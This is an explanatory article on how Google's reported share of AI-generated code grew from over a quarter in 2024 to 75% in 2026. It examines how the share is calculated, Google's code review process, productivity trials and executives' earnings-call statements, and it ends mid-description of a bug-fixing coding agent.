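# Google's share of AI-generated code, from 25% in 2024 to 75% in 2026

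## How code is written and approved at Google, and how an AI share is calculated

Google occasionally publishes the share of its new code that comes from AI. New code is what its engineers add in a given period. On 29 October 2024, Sundar Pichai (2024), chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, put the share at more than a quarter. A year later, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi put it at nearly half on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). On 22 April 2026, the company gave a figure of 75% in Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026), an announcement about its cloud business.

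An AI share is a fraction, so its value depends on what is counted in the numerator and denominator. The 2024 and 2026 figures also came with assurances about human approval, and how much those assurances mean depends on how Google approves code for its codebase.

### From workspace to codebase

Most Google engineers work in a single shared codebase, which held about two billion lines by 2017. They change it through changelists, which many other companies call pull requests. A changelist is a proposed set of edits, with a description, that engineers review and submit as a unit. Changelists typically improve or repair existing code. Wholly new code is the least common kind of change, according to the chapter on code review in Google's 2020 book *Software Engineering at Google*.

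An engineer at Google edits files in a private workspace, where she may use an AI tool that suggests lines as she types, and then builds and tests the program there. She uploads a snapshot of her edits, called a changelist, to Google's code review tool, Critique, which shows how the new files differ from the old. Automated checks called presubmits run tests and look for formatting errors and other problems, and they can block the changelist before any colleague sees it. Google expects every change to include tests and wants changes to be small. *Small CLs*, a Google guide for engineers, describes 100 lines as usually a reasonable size and 1,000 as usually too large, and it allows reviewers to reject a changelist for its size alone.

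A colleague then reviews the changelist and posts comments, and the engineer uploads a revised version. They repeat this until the reviewer marks the changelist LGTM, short for "looks good to me", which certifies that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it. Google requires two further approvals. An owner of the directory, often a senior engineer on the team, must agree that the code belongs there. Someone with "readability" in the programming language, a status engineers earn through training, must agree that the code follows the language's style and good practice.

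One reviewer usually gives all three approvals. An author who owns the directory and has readability needs only an LGTM from one colleague.

After some further checks the changelist enters the codebase, and testing continues. Engineers submit changes so fast that running every relevant test beforehand would take too much time and computing power, so Google postpones much of the testing. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*, a 2025 paper by the Google engineers Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, describes this later stage. At intervals a central system runs all the tests that recent changes could have affected. If the calendar fix broke something elsewhere, the failure shows up there one to two hours after submission. Other software then looks for the change responsible and may undo it without waiting for a person. When the paper appeared, Google limited this automatic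 rollback to changes that broke at least ten build or test targets. Four hours or more could pass before the engineer learned of the fault. The paper also presents a system that predicts which tests are likely to fail and runs those first, which cut the median time to detect a new breakage from 107 minutes to 37.

### What "approved by engineers" guarantees

Kondareddy and colleagues counted about 20,000 distinct breakages in three months of production data, all of which the checks before submission had missed. The count covers Google's whole output and does not separate human code from AI code, but it suggests that approval does not guarantee working code. In its chapter on code review, Google calls the practice "neither a panacea nor the only check" on correctness, and places more importance on whether other engineers will be able to understand the code later.

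Google requires review for almost every change, however small and whoever wrote it, with exceptions for some documentation and configuration. The phrase "approved by engineers" in the April 2026 announcement therefore means that AI-generated code is subject to the same rule as other code. At a minimum, an engineer looked at the code and agreed to it.

How many engineers look at the AI's code is less clear. With code completion, where a tool suggests the next characters or lines and the engineer accepts or ignores them, two people see the result: the author who accepted the suggestion and the colleague who reviewed the changelist. With a coding agent, which takes a task, edits files and runs tests over many steps, the engineer who set the task might count as the author, in which case a second engineer still has to approve the code. She might instead count as the reviewer, and then she could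 be the only person who looks at it. Google wrote the book's rules before coding agents existed, and the 2026 announcement does not specify which role she has. The 2024 wording is also ambiguous. Pichai said that engineers "reviewed and accepted" the AI's code, but "accepted" could refer to approving a change or to pressing a key to take a suggestion.

Approval also doesn't determine how closely a reviewer reads the code. Google had a lighter procedure for machine-made changes well before the current AI tools. When conventional software makes the same edit in hundreds of places, designated reviewers with authority over the entire codebase handle the low-risk cases. Google asks reviewers to keep comments few, since the person running the tool may have hundreds of changes in progress. The justification is that Google has already reviewed the process that generates the edits. That justification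 doesn't apply to a coding agent solving a new problem, and neither the 2024 nor the 2026 statement indicates whether an agent's code gets the lighter review or a full one.

Google engineers also use AI in code review. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, analysed 1,110 free-text survey answers that Google engineers gave in the third quarter of 2025 about how AI tools had affected their work. Most of the comments centred on code generation, code review, information seeking and testing, according to DORA's *Balancing AI tensions*. An engineer's approval may therefore rest partly on an AI tool's review of the code. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that "human review" can mean anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit, which makes it hard to compare companies.

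### The formula of June 2024

Google has published an exact definition of an AI share, for one tool. Satish Chandra and Maxim Tabachnyk, who worked on the company's internal programming tools, wanted a rough measure of how much code completion was contributing. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, defined it as follows:

AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (manually typed characters + accepted AI characters)

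They added that "characters from copy-pastes are not included in the denominator". The numerator also excludes pasted text, so it does not affect the calculated AI share.

Counting pasted text can change the result a lot. If an engineer types 300 characters, accepts 300 from AI suggestions and pastes 400 from another file, the formula gives an AI share of 300 ÷ 600, or 50%. If pasted text counts as part of the code, the share is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 30%. Both figures are defensible. The 50% describes how the engineer and the tool divided the work of composing text, and there is a good case for ignoring the pasted text if she was only moving an old function. The 30% describes the make-up of the text that ended up in the file.

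The formula has no term for deletion. Say the engineer in the example deletes 100 of the 300 characters she accepted and types 100 of her own instead. She has now typed 400 characters and accepted 300, so the formula gives an AI share of 300 ÷ 700, or about 43%. But of the 600 remaining characters that she typed or accepted, only 200 came from the AI, which is 33%. Taken as written, the formula counts characters when they are typed or accepted, so the AI share of the code that reaches the codebase after edits and review can be different.

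Chandra and Tabachnyk originally used the percentage to track the growth of one feature over time, and a consistent bias has little effect on a trend. The bias matters more when someone takes the percentage as a description of the finished code.

### Lines and changelists

The formula does not fit coding agents, because an agent changes the files itself, without anyone typing or accepting a suggestion. The engineer sees finished or half-finished work. To include agents, a company has to count at a different point, most naturally when the code is submitted, and in a different unit, such as lines or changelists.

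The AI share of code can differ widely depending on whether it is calculated by lines or by changelists. If, in one week, an agent writes one changelist of 2,000 lines and engineers write four that total 500 lines, the AI share is 80% by lines (2,000 of 2,500) and 20% by changelists (one of five).

That 2,000-line changelist is at least twice as large as Google's guidance recommends, and a reviewer could well send it back. If someone then splits it into twenty changelists of 100 lines each, AI has written 20 of 24 changelists, or 83%, even though the code is the same. A share counted by changelists therefore depends on how people divide the work, and agents may well divide it differently from engineers. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used this unit in October 2026 when it reported the share of its changes that agents write.

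Counting lines avoids the packaging problem but has two others. A line of routine test data counts as much as a line that fixes a difficult bug. A count of new code also leaves out deletions, though Google ranks removing dead code among the best changes an engineer can make. If an AI agent deleted 2,000 obsolete lines, the AI share would not change. Counting characters has the same problems.

AI and engineers often contribute to the same changelist. Suppose an agent drafts 100 lines and an engineer rewrites 40 of them before sending the changelist for review. A count by lines can credit AI with 60%, but only if a system has recorded which lines came from where. A count by changelists needs a rule for whether to class this one as wholly AI's, wholly the engineer's or mixed. Chan and colleagues treat this as a practical obstacle to measuring AI's part in research. They expect most outputs to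 be partly human and partly AI, and say organisations may have to build tracking systems before they can tell the parts apart. They mention a labelling standard for AI-generated code that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, proposed in 2026.

### How Google computes its executives' figures

Pichai in 2024 and Google in April 2026 both gave the AI share as a percentage of "all new code". Ashkenazi, answering an analyst's question about costs, said "nearly half of all code", without the word "new". Nobody named a unit of measurement or referred to a published method on these occasions.

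Pichai almost certainly didn't use the June 2024 formula for his figure. That formula covered only code completion, and it already gave an AI share of 50% four months before he spoke of more than a quarter. His method is hard to infer. The share would be lower if the denominator also included pasted text or code from teams that used the tool less. It would also be lower if Google counted code at submission and engineers discard many of the suggestions they accept. These are guesses, and several could be true together.

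The AI share would also depend on how Google counts the many edits that conventional software makes to its codebase, which are neither typed by hand nor produced by AI in the sense Pichai presumably meant. The share is lower if Google counts them all as non-AI code than if it leaves them out or counts some as AI's work. Engineers review much of Google's open-source code in a separate tool, Gerrit, and "at Google" may or may not include that code.

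The 2024 and 2026 figures may not be comparable. In April 2026 Google set its 75% beside "50% last fall", which suggests that it regards the 50% and 75% figures as comparable. But Google's engineers have moved towards agents since 2024, and a count of accepted suggestions could not capture the code that agents write. Google may have changed its method to include agents, in which case part of the rise from 25% to 75% comes from that change, or the 2024 method may already have been general enough to cover them. Google's public statements are compatible with either possibility.

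### What a share of code can measure

Even if Google published a complete definition, the percentage would be a good indicator of how much the company uses AI to write code but a poor indicator of how much work gets done. For example, if AI writes 100 of 400 new lines and engineers write the other 300, the AI share is 25%. If engineers keep writing 300 lines and AI's output grows to 900, the share rises to 75% and the company produces three times as much code. The share also rises to 75% if AI writes 300 lines and engineers cut back to 100, but the total stays at 400. In either case, the additional AI code could be better or worse than what engineers used to write.

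Chan and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation GovAI, looked for better measures of the automation of AI research and development, a narrower subject than Google's figure covers. They study this because it could speed up AI progress and weaken human oversight of it. Their introduction cites Google's 50% as a sign of wide adoption, but none of the fourteen metrics they propose is a share of code. Programming is only one part of a process that also includes choosing research ideas, running experiments and interpreting results. A laboratory could automate nearly all of its programming while people still made every important decision.

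Two of their proposals would measure much of what an AI share does not. One is to use software to record how researchers divide their time. A large shift from writing code to directing AI tools and checking their output would be strong evidence of automation, and the hours spent checking would show how much oversight people exercise. The other is to sample AI-generated changelists and record what sort of human review each received, how many defects it had, how serious they were, and when engineers found them (during review, later but before release, or after release). At Google, this would measure what "approved by engineers" achieves.

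According to the paper, even these measures are flawed. Screen time is a poor measure of mental effort, and a tired reviewer may spend less time on AI code while finding it harder to read. Defect counts depend on the tests and reviews used to find defects. Companies developed those checks to catch human mistakes, so if AI makes different ones, a low count could mean only that nobody has found them yet.

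## October 2024: more than a quarter of new code

On Alphabet's third-quarter earnings call on 29 October 2024, Pichai told investors that AI was generating "more than a quarter of all new code at Google" and that engineers then "reviewed and accepted" it. He said this "helps our engineers do more and move faster."

He said this at the end of a passage about organising the company "to operate with speed and agility". He had just described moving the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind, combining other teams, and using a small group to build NotebookLM, a research and note-taking tool. His next example was AI coding, which he said was "boosting productivity and efficiency", but he gave no figures for either.

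On her first call as finance chief, Ashkenazi linked the quarter's higher operating margin of 32% to progress in "re-engineering our cost structure" (Alphabet, *2024 Q3 Earnings Call*, 2024). CFO Dive reported that she wanted to find "further efficiencies" across the organisation.

McKenna (2024), in *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*, set Pichai's figure against a common complaint that technology companies spent heavily on AI without reporting any tangible effect on productivity or savings. The figure only partly answers that complaint, because it measures how much Google used AI, not how much it gained from it. McKenna also reported that Alphabet employed over 1,000 fewer people than a year earlier, but the company was consolidating teams at the time, so the drop may have had nothing to do with AI.

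The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*, an industry newsletter from the same week, emphasized the human review more than the percentage. Google still had people check the AI's code, even though it has some of the most extensive automated testing in the industry.

### How code completion works

Google's main AI coding tools in 2024 worked inside the editor, usually on a few words or lines at a time. Code completion was the most established. Its developers described it before Pichai's statement in *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) and after it in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026), which covers the version in use in March 2025.

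When an engineer types in the middle of a function, the software first gathers context, meaning the code around her cursor. In 2022 this was 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. By 2025 the limit was about 8,000, and the software filled the extra room with her recent edits in other open files and passages that shared words with the code she was writing. It sends each passage with the heading of the function or class that contains it, which gives the model some indication of where the passage belongs.

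The model then predicts what comes next. Google trained the 2022 model on its own codebase by hiding the rest of a line, and some of the lines after it, for the model to fill in. Later versions also learned from keystroke-by-keystroke records of engineers' editing. A suggestion is useless once the engineer has typed past it, so Google kept the 2022 model small, at about half a billion parameters, and capped the later version's output at 128 tokens.

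A language model can produce code that looks right but calls a function that doesn't exist. In the 2022 system, conventional software filtered the suggestions by checking whether each object existed, whether a function had the right number of inputs and whether the types of data matched. About 8% of suggestions in the programming language Go would not have compiled, and the filter removed 80% of those. Engineers' acceptance rate for single-line suggestions rose 1.9-fold in the six weeks after Google added the checks, compared with 1.3-fold in languages without them. Tabachnyk and Nikolov attributed the difference to greater trust but did not test that explanation.

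If the suggestion is `Build()`, the rest of the word appears in grey after the cursor. The engineer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. If she types a "u", the later version can reuse its earlier prediction and still offer `Build()`, whereas a new prediction might have been `Bundle()`. By March 2025 the average accepted suggestion added 62 characters, so one press of Tab could add a line or more to the count of AI-generated code.

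By then Google also had Smart Paste, which adjusts code after an engineer pastes it. If an engineer copies a function that rounds down to make one that rounds up, the tool can suggest the new name and operators. *Smart Paste for context-aware adjustments to pasted code* (Forte and Revaj, 2024) reports on its use by about 40,000 engineers. The model had a sufficiently confident suggestion for 48.4% of pastes, but many suggestions disappeared before anyone could read them. Engineers accepted a suggestion for 6.9% of all pastes. With another tool, Transform Code, an engineer selects some lines, types a short request such as "add tests" and reviews the proposed edit. Chandra and Tabachnyk also reported that AI was helping engineers address more than 8% of code review comments.

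Pichai did not say which of these tools his figure covered.

### From 3% in 2022 to 50% in June 2024

Google had been publishing figures on code completion for two years before the call. In July 2022, Tabachnyk and Nikolov reported on more than 10,000 developers who had used it over three months in eight programming languages. They accepted 25% of single-line suggestions, which made up 2.6% of new code, measured in characters. A smaller group of more than 5,000 also received multi-line suggestions and accepted 34% of them, which made up another 0.6%.

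The 2022 report also found that developers with single-line completion spent 6% less time than a control group between one build or test of their program and the next, a result that was statistically significant at the 90% confidence level. Google initially reported that these developers also switched context less often, but withdrew that claim six weeks later because it could not confirm it statistically.

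By June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk put the acceptance rate at 37% and AI's share of characters at 50%. They credited larger models, better selection of context, changes to the interface, and training on records of which suggestions engineers had accepted, rejected or corrected.

The AI share had risen about sixteenfold, while the acceptance rate had risen by less than half. Longer and more frequent suggestions could explain much of this gap, but so could a change in the formula. The 2024 formula left out pasted text, while the 2022 report gave a fraction of "all code added" without specifying whether that included pasted text.

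### Why the 50% came before "more than a quarter"

Pichai's October figure was about half the June one, most likely because it included pasted text in the total and the June figure didn't. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues calculated the share of code that came from AI code completion over four weeks in March 2025. It was 28.7% with pasted text in the denominator and 70.6% without it.

Together, the two percentages imply that out of every 1,000 characters, engineers accepted 287 from the AI, typed about 120 and pasted about 593. *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Revaj and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that engineers at Google paste code four times more often than they type it. The 28.7% excludes pastes of whole files and pastes of 1,000 characters or more, and would be lower if it included them.

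If pasted text made up the same proportion in 2024, the June figure of 50% would have been about 20% with pastes included. Going the other way, a share of 25% with pastes would have been about 61% without them. That lies between the 50% of June 2024 and the 70.6% of March 2025, roughly where a steady rise would have put it in October. The published figures therefore fit together if Pichai's included pasted text:

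| Date | AI share | Pasted text in the denominator? | Acceptance rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | about 3% | not stated | 25–34% | Tabachnyk and Nikolov |
| June 2024 | 50% | no | 37% | Chandra and Tabachnyk |
| October 2024 | more than 25% | not stated | not stated | Pichai |
| March 2025 | 28.7% | yes, except large pastes | 45% | Tabachnyk and colleagues |
| March 2025 | 70.6% | no | 45% | Tabachnyk and colleagues |

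Deleted code may also have played a part. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released in February 2025, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described Pichai's figure as 25% of "the characters that we're checking into our code base". That would mean Google counts code when engineers submit it, by which time they have deleted many of the suggestions they accepted. Nguyen and colleagues found that only 54% of the characters added by code completion were still in the file after 30 minutes.

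Deletion on that scale would probably not be enough by itself. If engineers accept 100 AI-generated characters and type 100 themselves, then keep everything they typed but only 54 of the accepted characters, the AI share falls from 50% to 35%. It would fall less if they also deleted some of their own typing, and more if they kept removing AI code after the first half hour. Dean was also citing the figure from memory ("Sundar, I think, has said"), so his wording is weak evidence about the method.

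Google has not publicly explained the difference, and Tabachnyk and colleagues do not connect either of their formulas to Pichai's figure. If his figure included pasted text, "more than a quarter" understates how much engineers were relying on completion, because AI would already have been supplying more than half of the text they did not paste.

### Google's randomised trial

A few months before the earnings call, Google ran an experiment to test whether AI helps its engineers "move faster". Paradis, Grey and colleagues published the results in the same month as the call, in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024).

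The trial took place in June and July 2024 with 96 full-time Google engineers who knew C++ and had worked at the company for at least a year. All received training in code completion, Smart Paste and a tool that edits code from written requests. The researchers then randomly assigned 48 engineers to work with the three tools on and 48 to work with them off.

Everyone had to build the same service, which recorded a fictional product's messages in Google's storage system. They started from a changelist of ten files and 474 lines, and had to navigate unfamiliar code, write and edit several kinds of file, and run tests. The task was complete when all the tests passed.

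Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes for those without it. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, the researchers estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result is not statistically significant (p = 0.086), although the simpler comparison between the two groups was (p = 0.038).

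The adjustment matters because the groups differed by chance. In the AI group, 44% of engineers said they spent five or more hours a day coding, compared with 28% in the other group, and people who coded that much tended to finish faster anyway. Some of the apparent benefit of AI may therefore have come from this difference between the groups. The trial is reasonable evidence that the tools saved time on this task, but the size of the saving is very uncertain.

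Inferring a company's output from one task is even harder. Suppose an engineer spends a third of her week on work like this and the rest on design, meetings and reviewing other people's code. Saving 21% of that third frees about 7% of her week. Google gets more software only if she uses that time well and her colleagues can review the additional changes. Paradis and colleagues also point out that real work "often has no obvious nor definitive solution", whereas their task had to fit into three hours and ended when the tests passed. They did not examine code quality and acknowledged a risk of bias because they were evaluating their own team's tools.

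Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues instead ran an observational study of Transform Code in everyday work. They compared about 36,000 developers who started using the tool during 2024 with 18,000 who had not by December, adjusting for factors such as seniority, role and programming language. They estimated that adopting it raised the number of changelists a developer submitted each month by 17.5%, with a confidence interval of 15.9% to 19.0%.

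That estimate is much more precise than the trial's and covers output across many kinds of work. But the developers chose when to start using the tool, and some may well have started just as they moved from planning a project to writing it, when they would have submitted more changelists anyway. Tabachnyk and colleagues accept that this could have affected the size of the gain. They think the gain was real because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand and the effect lasted for months, although it was largest in the first two months. They found no significant change in the time developers spent actively coding each changelist, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tool made the coding itself faster.

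Neither study is enough to judge how useful AI coding tools are in general, because results vary with the tools and the people using them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites a July 2025 trial by the evaluation organisation METR in which AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. Google's tools have also changed since 2024. Tabachnyk and colleagues place code completion and Transform Code in the first of three stages, in which AI acts as a "pair programmer", and expect AI to take on whole tasks under supervision in the second. By April 2026, more than 40,000 Google engineers were using coding agents every week, according to Google's Addy Osmani (quoted in Willison, 2026).

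## April 2025 to February 2026: from 30% to about half

On 24 April 2025, an analyst asked Pichai where Google was using AI internally and whether it could supplement the workforce. Pichai recalled the earlier AI share of code as 25% and said it had since passed 30% (Alphabet, *2025 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2025). He repeated the 30% figure on a podcast in June (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). Fitzpatrick, a senior vice president, gave the same number in August in *14 ways Googlers use AI to work smarter* (2025).

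By October 2025, AI was generating nearly half of Google's code. Pichai (2025) first reported the figure in *Gemini Enterprise*, a product announcement, and Ashkenazi repeated it on Alphabet's third-quarter call. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi put the share at about 50%.

| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2025 | Pichai | Earnings call | "code that's checked in involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions"; "well over 30% now" |
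| 5 June 2025 | Pichai | Lex Fridman podcast | "30% of code now uses AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is" |
| 18 August 2025 | Fitzpatrick | Google blog | "AI helps generate 30% of new code written at Google" |
| 9 October 2025 | Pichai | Google blog | "nearly half of all new code at Google is generated by AI" |
| 29 October 2025 | Ashkenazi | Earnings call | "nearly half of all code generated by AI" |
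| 4 February 2026 | Ashkenazi | Earnings call | "About 50% of our codes are written by agents, coding agents" |

Over these ten months, the reported measure changes from accepted suggestions to AI-generated code, and then to code written by agents. These can be very different quantities. Suppose a team checks in 1,000 lines, of which 300 came from suggestions that engineers accepted, 150 from coding agents and 550 from people. Accepted suggestions make up 30% of the code, AI generated 45% of it, and agents wrote 15%. If the lines arrived in ten changelists and eight contained at least one accepted suggestion, 80% of the changelists "involve" AI.

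### Accepted suggestions and generated code

In October 2024, Pichai described the code as "generated by AI", as The Pragmatic Engineer reported at the time. In April 2025 he described the same figure as code that involves accepted suggestions, and in October 2025 he returned almost word for word to the 2024 phrase. He seems to have used the two descriptions interchangeably, so a change of phrase is weak evidence that Google changed its method.

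Pichai probably used "involves" loosely. Code completion alone supplied 28.7% of characters in March 2025, with most pasted text included in the total. If Google had counted every changelist with at least one accepted suggestion, the share would almost certainly have been far above 30%. The 28.7% is also close to the figure Pichai gave a month later, and tools such as Transform Code could account for the difference. This is consistent with his figures including pasted text, unlike the one from June 2024.

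"Checked in" may be more informative, because it suggests that Google counts code when it is submitted. Such a count can include code that agents write, unlike the formula that Chandra and Tabachnyk published. Jeff Dean had described the figure in similar words in February 2025. But both remarks were offhand, and neither man was explaining a method.

Journalists changed the meaning of Pichai's April sentence when they reported it. Goldman (2025), in *The new CEO flex*, an article on chief executives who cite such percentages, reported that AI now generated over 30% of Google's code. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) took the 30% to be the share of employees who accept AI-suggested code. The transcript doesn't support CRN's reading, because Pichai's "that number" refers back to 25% of code.

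Ashkenazi was probably also speaking loosely when she said "all code" in October 2025. Pichai had said "nearly half" of new code twenty days earlier, and much of Google's codebase was written before these tools existed.

### From 30% in August to nearly half in October

Fitzpatrick's 30% in August came only seven weeks before Pichai's "nearly half" in October, but it was probably out of date, since Pichai had already said "well over 30%" in April. From April, the share rose by something like 15 percentage points in under six months, compared with less than ten in the six months before. The growth sped up, though less abruptly than the August and October statements suggest.

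Coding agents are the most likely reason. In April Pichai mentioned "early agentic workflows". On the second-quarter call in July, he gave no new figures on internal efficiency when an analyst asked for them, but he said that Google was beginning to roll out agentic coding to its software engineers and that use had grown "particularly over the last few weeks" (Alphabet, 2025). He added that the same tools had had "a lot of friction points" a few months earlier.

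AI coding at Google had plenty of room to grow. Business Today (2025) reported that Brian Saluzzo, a vice president responsible for Google's core technical infrastructure, told staff that summer that half of those with access to Cider, an AI coding assistant, used it weekly. He wanted AI in more coding work "urgently". Since an agent can write whole files, Google's share of AI-generated code could rise a lot even if only a minority of engineers switched to agents.

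A change in what Google counted could also have contributed. In the example of the 1,000 lines, adding the agents' code to a measure that previously covered only accepted suggestions raises the AI share from 30% to 45%, even though nobody works differently. Google would have had good reason to make that change just as agents were coming into use, so it is hard for outsiders to tell the two explanations apart.

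### "Written by agents"

Ashkenazi's figure in February 2026 probably covered all AI-generated code, although her wording attributed half of Google's code to agents alone. If she meant that literally, it would be the most important change, and code completion would have pushed AI's total share above half. But in April 2026 Google compared its new figure of 75% with 50% "last fall", and both figures covered AI-generated code in general. Pichai also said then that Google was "now shifting to truly agentic workflows", as NDTV reported, which would be an odd description if agents had already been writing half the code for months.

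Ashkenazi described the number as something "Sundar mentioned in the past". She was probably repeating the autumn figure and using "agents" to mean AI coding tools in general. But Computer Weekly's *Half of Google's software development now AI-generated* reported that coding agents were generating as much as half of Alphabet's code. If February's number was a repeat, it shouldn't count as a separate data point. A chart that included it would show the share staying flat all winter and then rising 25 points in under three months.

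### Engineering velocity

When Fridman asked Pichai in June 2025 how worried programmers should be about their jobs, Pichai mentioned the 30% only briefly and said "the most important metric" was how much AI had increased engineering velocity, Google's term for how much its engineers get done in a given time. Google estimated the increase at 10% across the company.

Fridman replied that he felt about five times as productive as a programmer and expected Google's gain to grow. Pichai agreed that more capable agents would bring the next big increase, but he called 10% "a massive number" for an organisation with tens of thousands of engineers. For example, a 10% gain across 30,000 engineers would be like having 3,000 more. He described velocity and the share of code as "two different things".

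Fitzpatrick repeated the 10% figure in August and credited it to AI's help throughout software development, including code review, testing and migrations. Some of the gain may therefore come from work that produces no new code, such as finding the cause of a bug. Pichai said that velocity was hard to measure and that Google tried to do it rigorously. Neither explained what Google counts as output or how it estimates what engineers would have done without AI, an estimate that is difficult to make once most engineers use the tools.

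A 30% share can easily go with a 10% gain, because writing code is only part of the job. If coding takes up a fraction *f* of an engineer's time and AI cuts that part by a fraction *s*, she can do the same work in 1 − *fs* of the time:

gain in output = 1 ÷ (1 − *fs*) − 1

The trial by Paradis and colleagues gives a rough value for *s* of 21%. At that value, an engineer would have to spend about 43% of her time on the kind of work in the trial to get 10% more done. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, an engineer who codes for a third of her week would get only 50% more done, far less than Fridman's fivefold figure.

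The AI share does not appear in this formula, and it is a poor guide to *s*. The average accepted completion is 62 characters long, which would take about 12 seconds to type at five characters a second. But the engineer has to read a suggestion before accepting it, and at an acceptance rate of 45%, she also sees more than one she doesn't accept for each one she does. She may save only a few seconds, and working out what the code should do takes as long as before.

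The company-wide figure is also an average that includes engineers who hardly use AI. Studies of people who had a particular tool tend to find larger effects. Paradis and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot completed 26% more pull requests.

Some of the time saved in writing code goes into checking it. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), a paper on adopting coding agents, notes that METR's researchers partly attributed the slowdown in their trial to extra review and correcting suggestions. *Vibe Coding* cites data from Faros AI, which tracks the activity of software teams, on 22,000 developers in May 2026. Individual gains had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. These figures come from outside Google, and they are growth rates,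 so the added review could still take fewer hours than AI saved.

Engineers can also like the tools without saving much time. In a survey of 2,898 engineers at another company, *Beyond the Commit* (2026) found that 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with GitHub Copilot, while about 60% reported saving less than an hour. The time savings are the engineers' own estimates, and people may badly overestimate or underestimate how much time they save.

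*AI-driven Software Development* recommends judging success by indicators such as defect density and the time it takes to deliver a change, and Pichai also prefers to measure velocity. But his October post put the share at nearly half without giving a new figure for velocity, and Ashkenazi cited only the share when she answered investors that month and in February. Google's statements from this period therefore show a large rise in the use of AI, but not whether the 10% figure for velocity also rose.

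### Paying for $175–185 billion of capital spending

Ashkenazi gave her February figure when Eric Sheridan, a Goldman Sachs analyst, asked how Alphabet would keep finding operating efficiencies to fund its investments. The company had just told investors it expected capital spending of $175–185 billion in 2026, mostly on servers, data centres and networking equipment. That was about twice the $91.4 billion it spent in 2025, and more than the $164.7 billion in cash its operations generated that year.

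When Alphabet buys a server, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the machine. The yearly charge, called depreciation, reduces reported profit. Alphabet's total depreciation rose 38% in 2025, from $15.3 billion to $21.1 billion, and Ashkenazi expected it to grow faster in 2026. Lower costs elsewhere can offset part of that charge and free up cash for more servers. She made her October 2025 statement in reply to a very similar question from Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan about making room for rising infrastructure costs.

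In February she listed coding among several efficiencies, along with building data centres economically and using AI agents in finance to pay and reconcile invoices. She said AI-written code "helps our engineers do more, move faster with the current footprint."

Faster coding could offset only a small part of Alphabet's capital spending. If Alphabet has 50,000 engineers who each cost $400,000 a year, or $20 billion in total, a 10% gain in engineering velocity would be worth roughly $2 billion a year. That is about a third of the rise in depreciation in 2025 and little more than 1% of the capital spending planned for 2026. Alphabet would save this money only if it employed fewer engineers than it otherwise would. If the same engineers build more software instead, any return would come later, through better products and higher revenue.

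Ashkenazi presumably used "footprint" to mean the existing workforce. Computer Weekly took her answer to suggest that Alphabet did not need more software developers, which goes further than what she said. She had said earlier on the call that the company would keep hiring in areas such as AI and cloud computing, and Pichai had told Fridman that Google planned to hire more engineers in 2026.

Their statements are more consistent with slower growth in staff. In October 2025 Ashkenazi listed "moderating the pace of headcount growth" as an efficiency. Pichai made a similar case at a meeting with employees that summer, which NDTV reported from audio obtained by CNBC. He said companies usually respond to a period of extraordinary investment by "adding a lot of headcount", but this time Google would have to "accomplish more" by using AI to raise productivity.

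## April 2026: 75% and the move to coding agents

Pichai announced the 75% figure, up from 50% the previous autumn, on 22 April 2026. He did so in a blog post for Cloud Next, Google's conference for business customers of its cloud services. The figure appeared in a passage about Google being "customer zero", meaning its staff use its technology before customers do. Most earlier figures had come up on earnings calls, while this one also helped to advertise coding tools that Google sells.

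Pichai added that Google was "now shifting to truly agentic workflows", in which engineers assign whole tasks to coding agents and check the results. He said that agents and engineers had finished a complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. He also said that the team behind the Gemini app for Mac had used Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, to go from an idea to a prototype in a few days, but he did not say how long such a prototype used to take. A week later, on Alphabet's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), he said that engineers were "building at a faster velocity", but in his prepared remarks he gave no figure for velocity and did not mention the 75%.

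Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) treated the shift as complete, reporting that engineers now supervise autonomous teams instead of prompting an AI for code. Pichai's word, "shifting", was more cautious, and the 75% covers all AI-generated code, including any that engineers accepted as suggestions. Google co-founder Sergey Brin also seems to have thought the shift was far from complete. According to Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026), he told staff in a memo obtained by The Information that Google had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and turn its models into "primary developers".

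### How a coding agent fixes a bug

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, describes a coding agent as a language model run in a loop with access to tools. Unlike code completion, an agent can look up more of the codebase as it works, run the tests and use the results to decide what to do next.

Passerine, one of Google's agents, fixes bugs in the company's own codebase. Google has described it in detail in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026). Suppose someone reports that a calendar app crashes whenever a user opens an event with no location.

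A filter first drops bug reports that are too vague or don't call for a code change. If the calendar bug passes, the model receives the report's title and description, some general instructions and a set of tools. It can search the codebase, open and edit files, run particular tests or declare the job finished.

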